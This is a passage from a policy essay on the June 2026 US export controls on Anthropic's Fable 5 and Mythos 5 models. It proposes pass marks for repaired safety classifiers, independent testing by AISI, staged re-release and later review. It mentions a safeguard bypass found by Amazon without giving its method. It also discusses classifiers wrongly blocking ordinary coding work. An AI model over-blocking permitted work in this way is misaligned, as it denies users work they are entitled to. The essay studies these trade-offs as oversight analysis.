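When officials impose a restriction, they should state then, or within a few days, what will end it. Nobody did so publicly in June 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government on "undisclosed risks" before Mythos 5's partial return. In his letter lifting the controls, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. The quoted passage gives no pass mark or deadline.

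An agreed standard would set a number for each of the five tests. For example, the new classifier might have to block 99% of the unseen wordings and every earlier bypass, while wrongful blocks in coding rise by no more than one percentage point. Without a limit on wrongful blocks, a developer eager to restore access could pass the other tests by blocking almost everything. Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could make such standards general by publishing a control in a holding category of its export list, so that every developer would know the thresholds.

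A restriction should also end, even without a repair, if a sound comparison shows that the bypass gives attackers nothing new. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's finding, Fable 5 could have returned with its old classifier, and programmers would not have faced the extra blocks.

The tester should be neither the developer nor the department that imposed the restriction. The UK's AISI is an obvious candidate for American models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have had ongoing access to the company's systems, and Transformer notes that the system cards for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 list several faults found by AISI and none by CAISI. However, the June directive's licence requirement, as written, covered AISI's British staff. A future order could exempt named testers.

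The models returned in stages that, as far as outsiders can tell, were based on who the users were rather than on results. Mythos 5 returned first, to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but this could not test the repair to Fable 5 because Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 then returned to users worldwide all at once on Anthropic's own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. A more cautious plan would have given it to verified customers and paid testers for a few days first. The customers' use would have shown how often the classifier blocked real work, and the testers would have looked for new bypasses, which honest customers have little reason to do.

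Staged access gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the first users. During the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to "the government picking the customers". Publishing the criteria for joining each stage would partly address his objection.

Monitoring has to continue after access is restored, because a repair that passes every test can still fail against a technique nobody has tried. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant bypasses and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them. This is more useful than a general promise to watch for misuse, though it leaves Anthropic to decide which bypasses are significant.

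Finally, both the restriction and the repair need a review date, because what a developer permits changes over time. In September 2026, less than three months after the June repair, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1, the next version, would let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as its Opus 5 model already did. This would allow much of the work that the repair was built to stop. Most of what Amazon obtained in June would probably be permitted under that policy, although the exploit demonstration might not. Anthropic also said the new version's safeguards produced fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.
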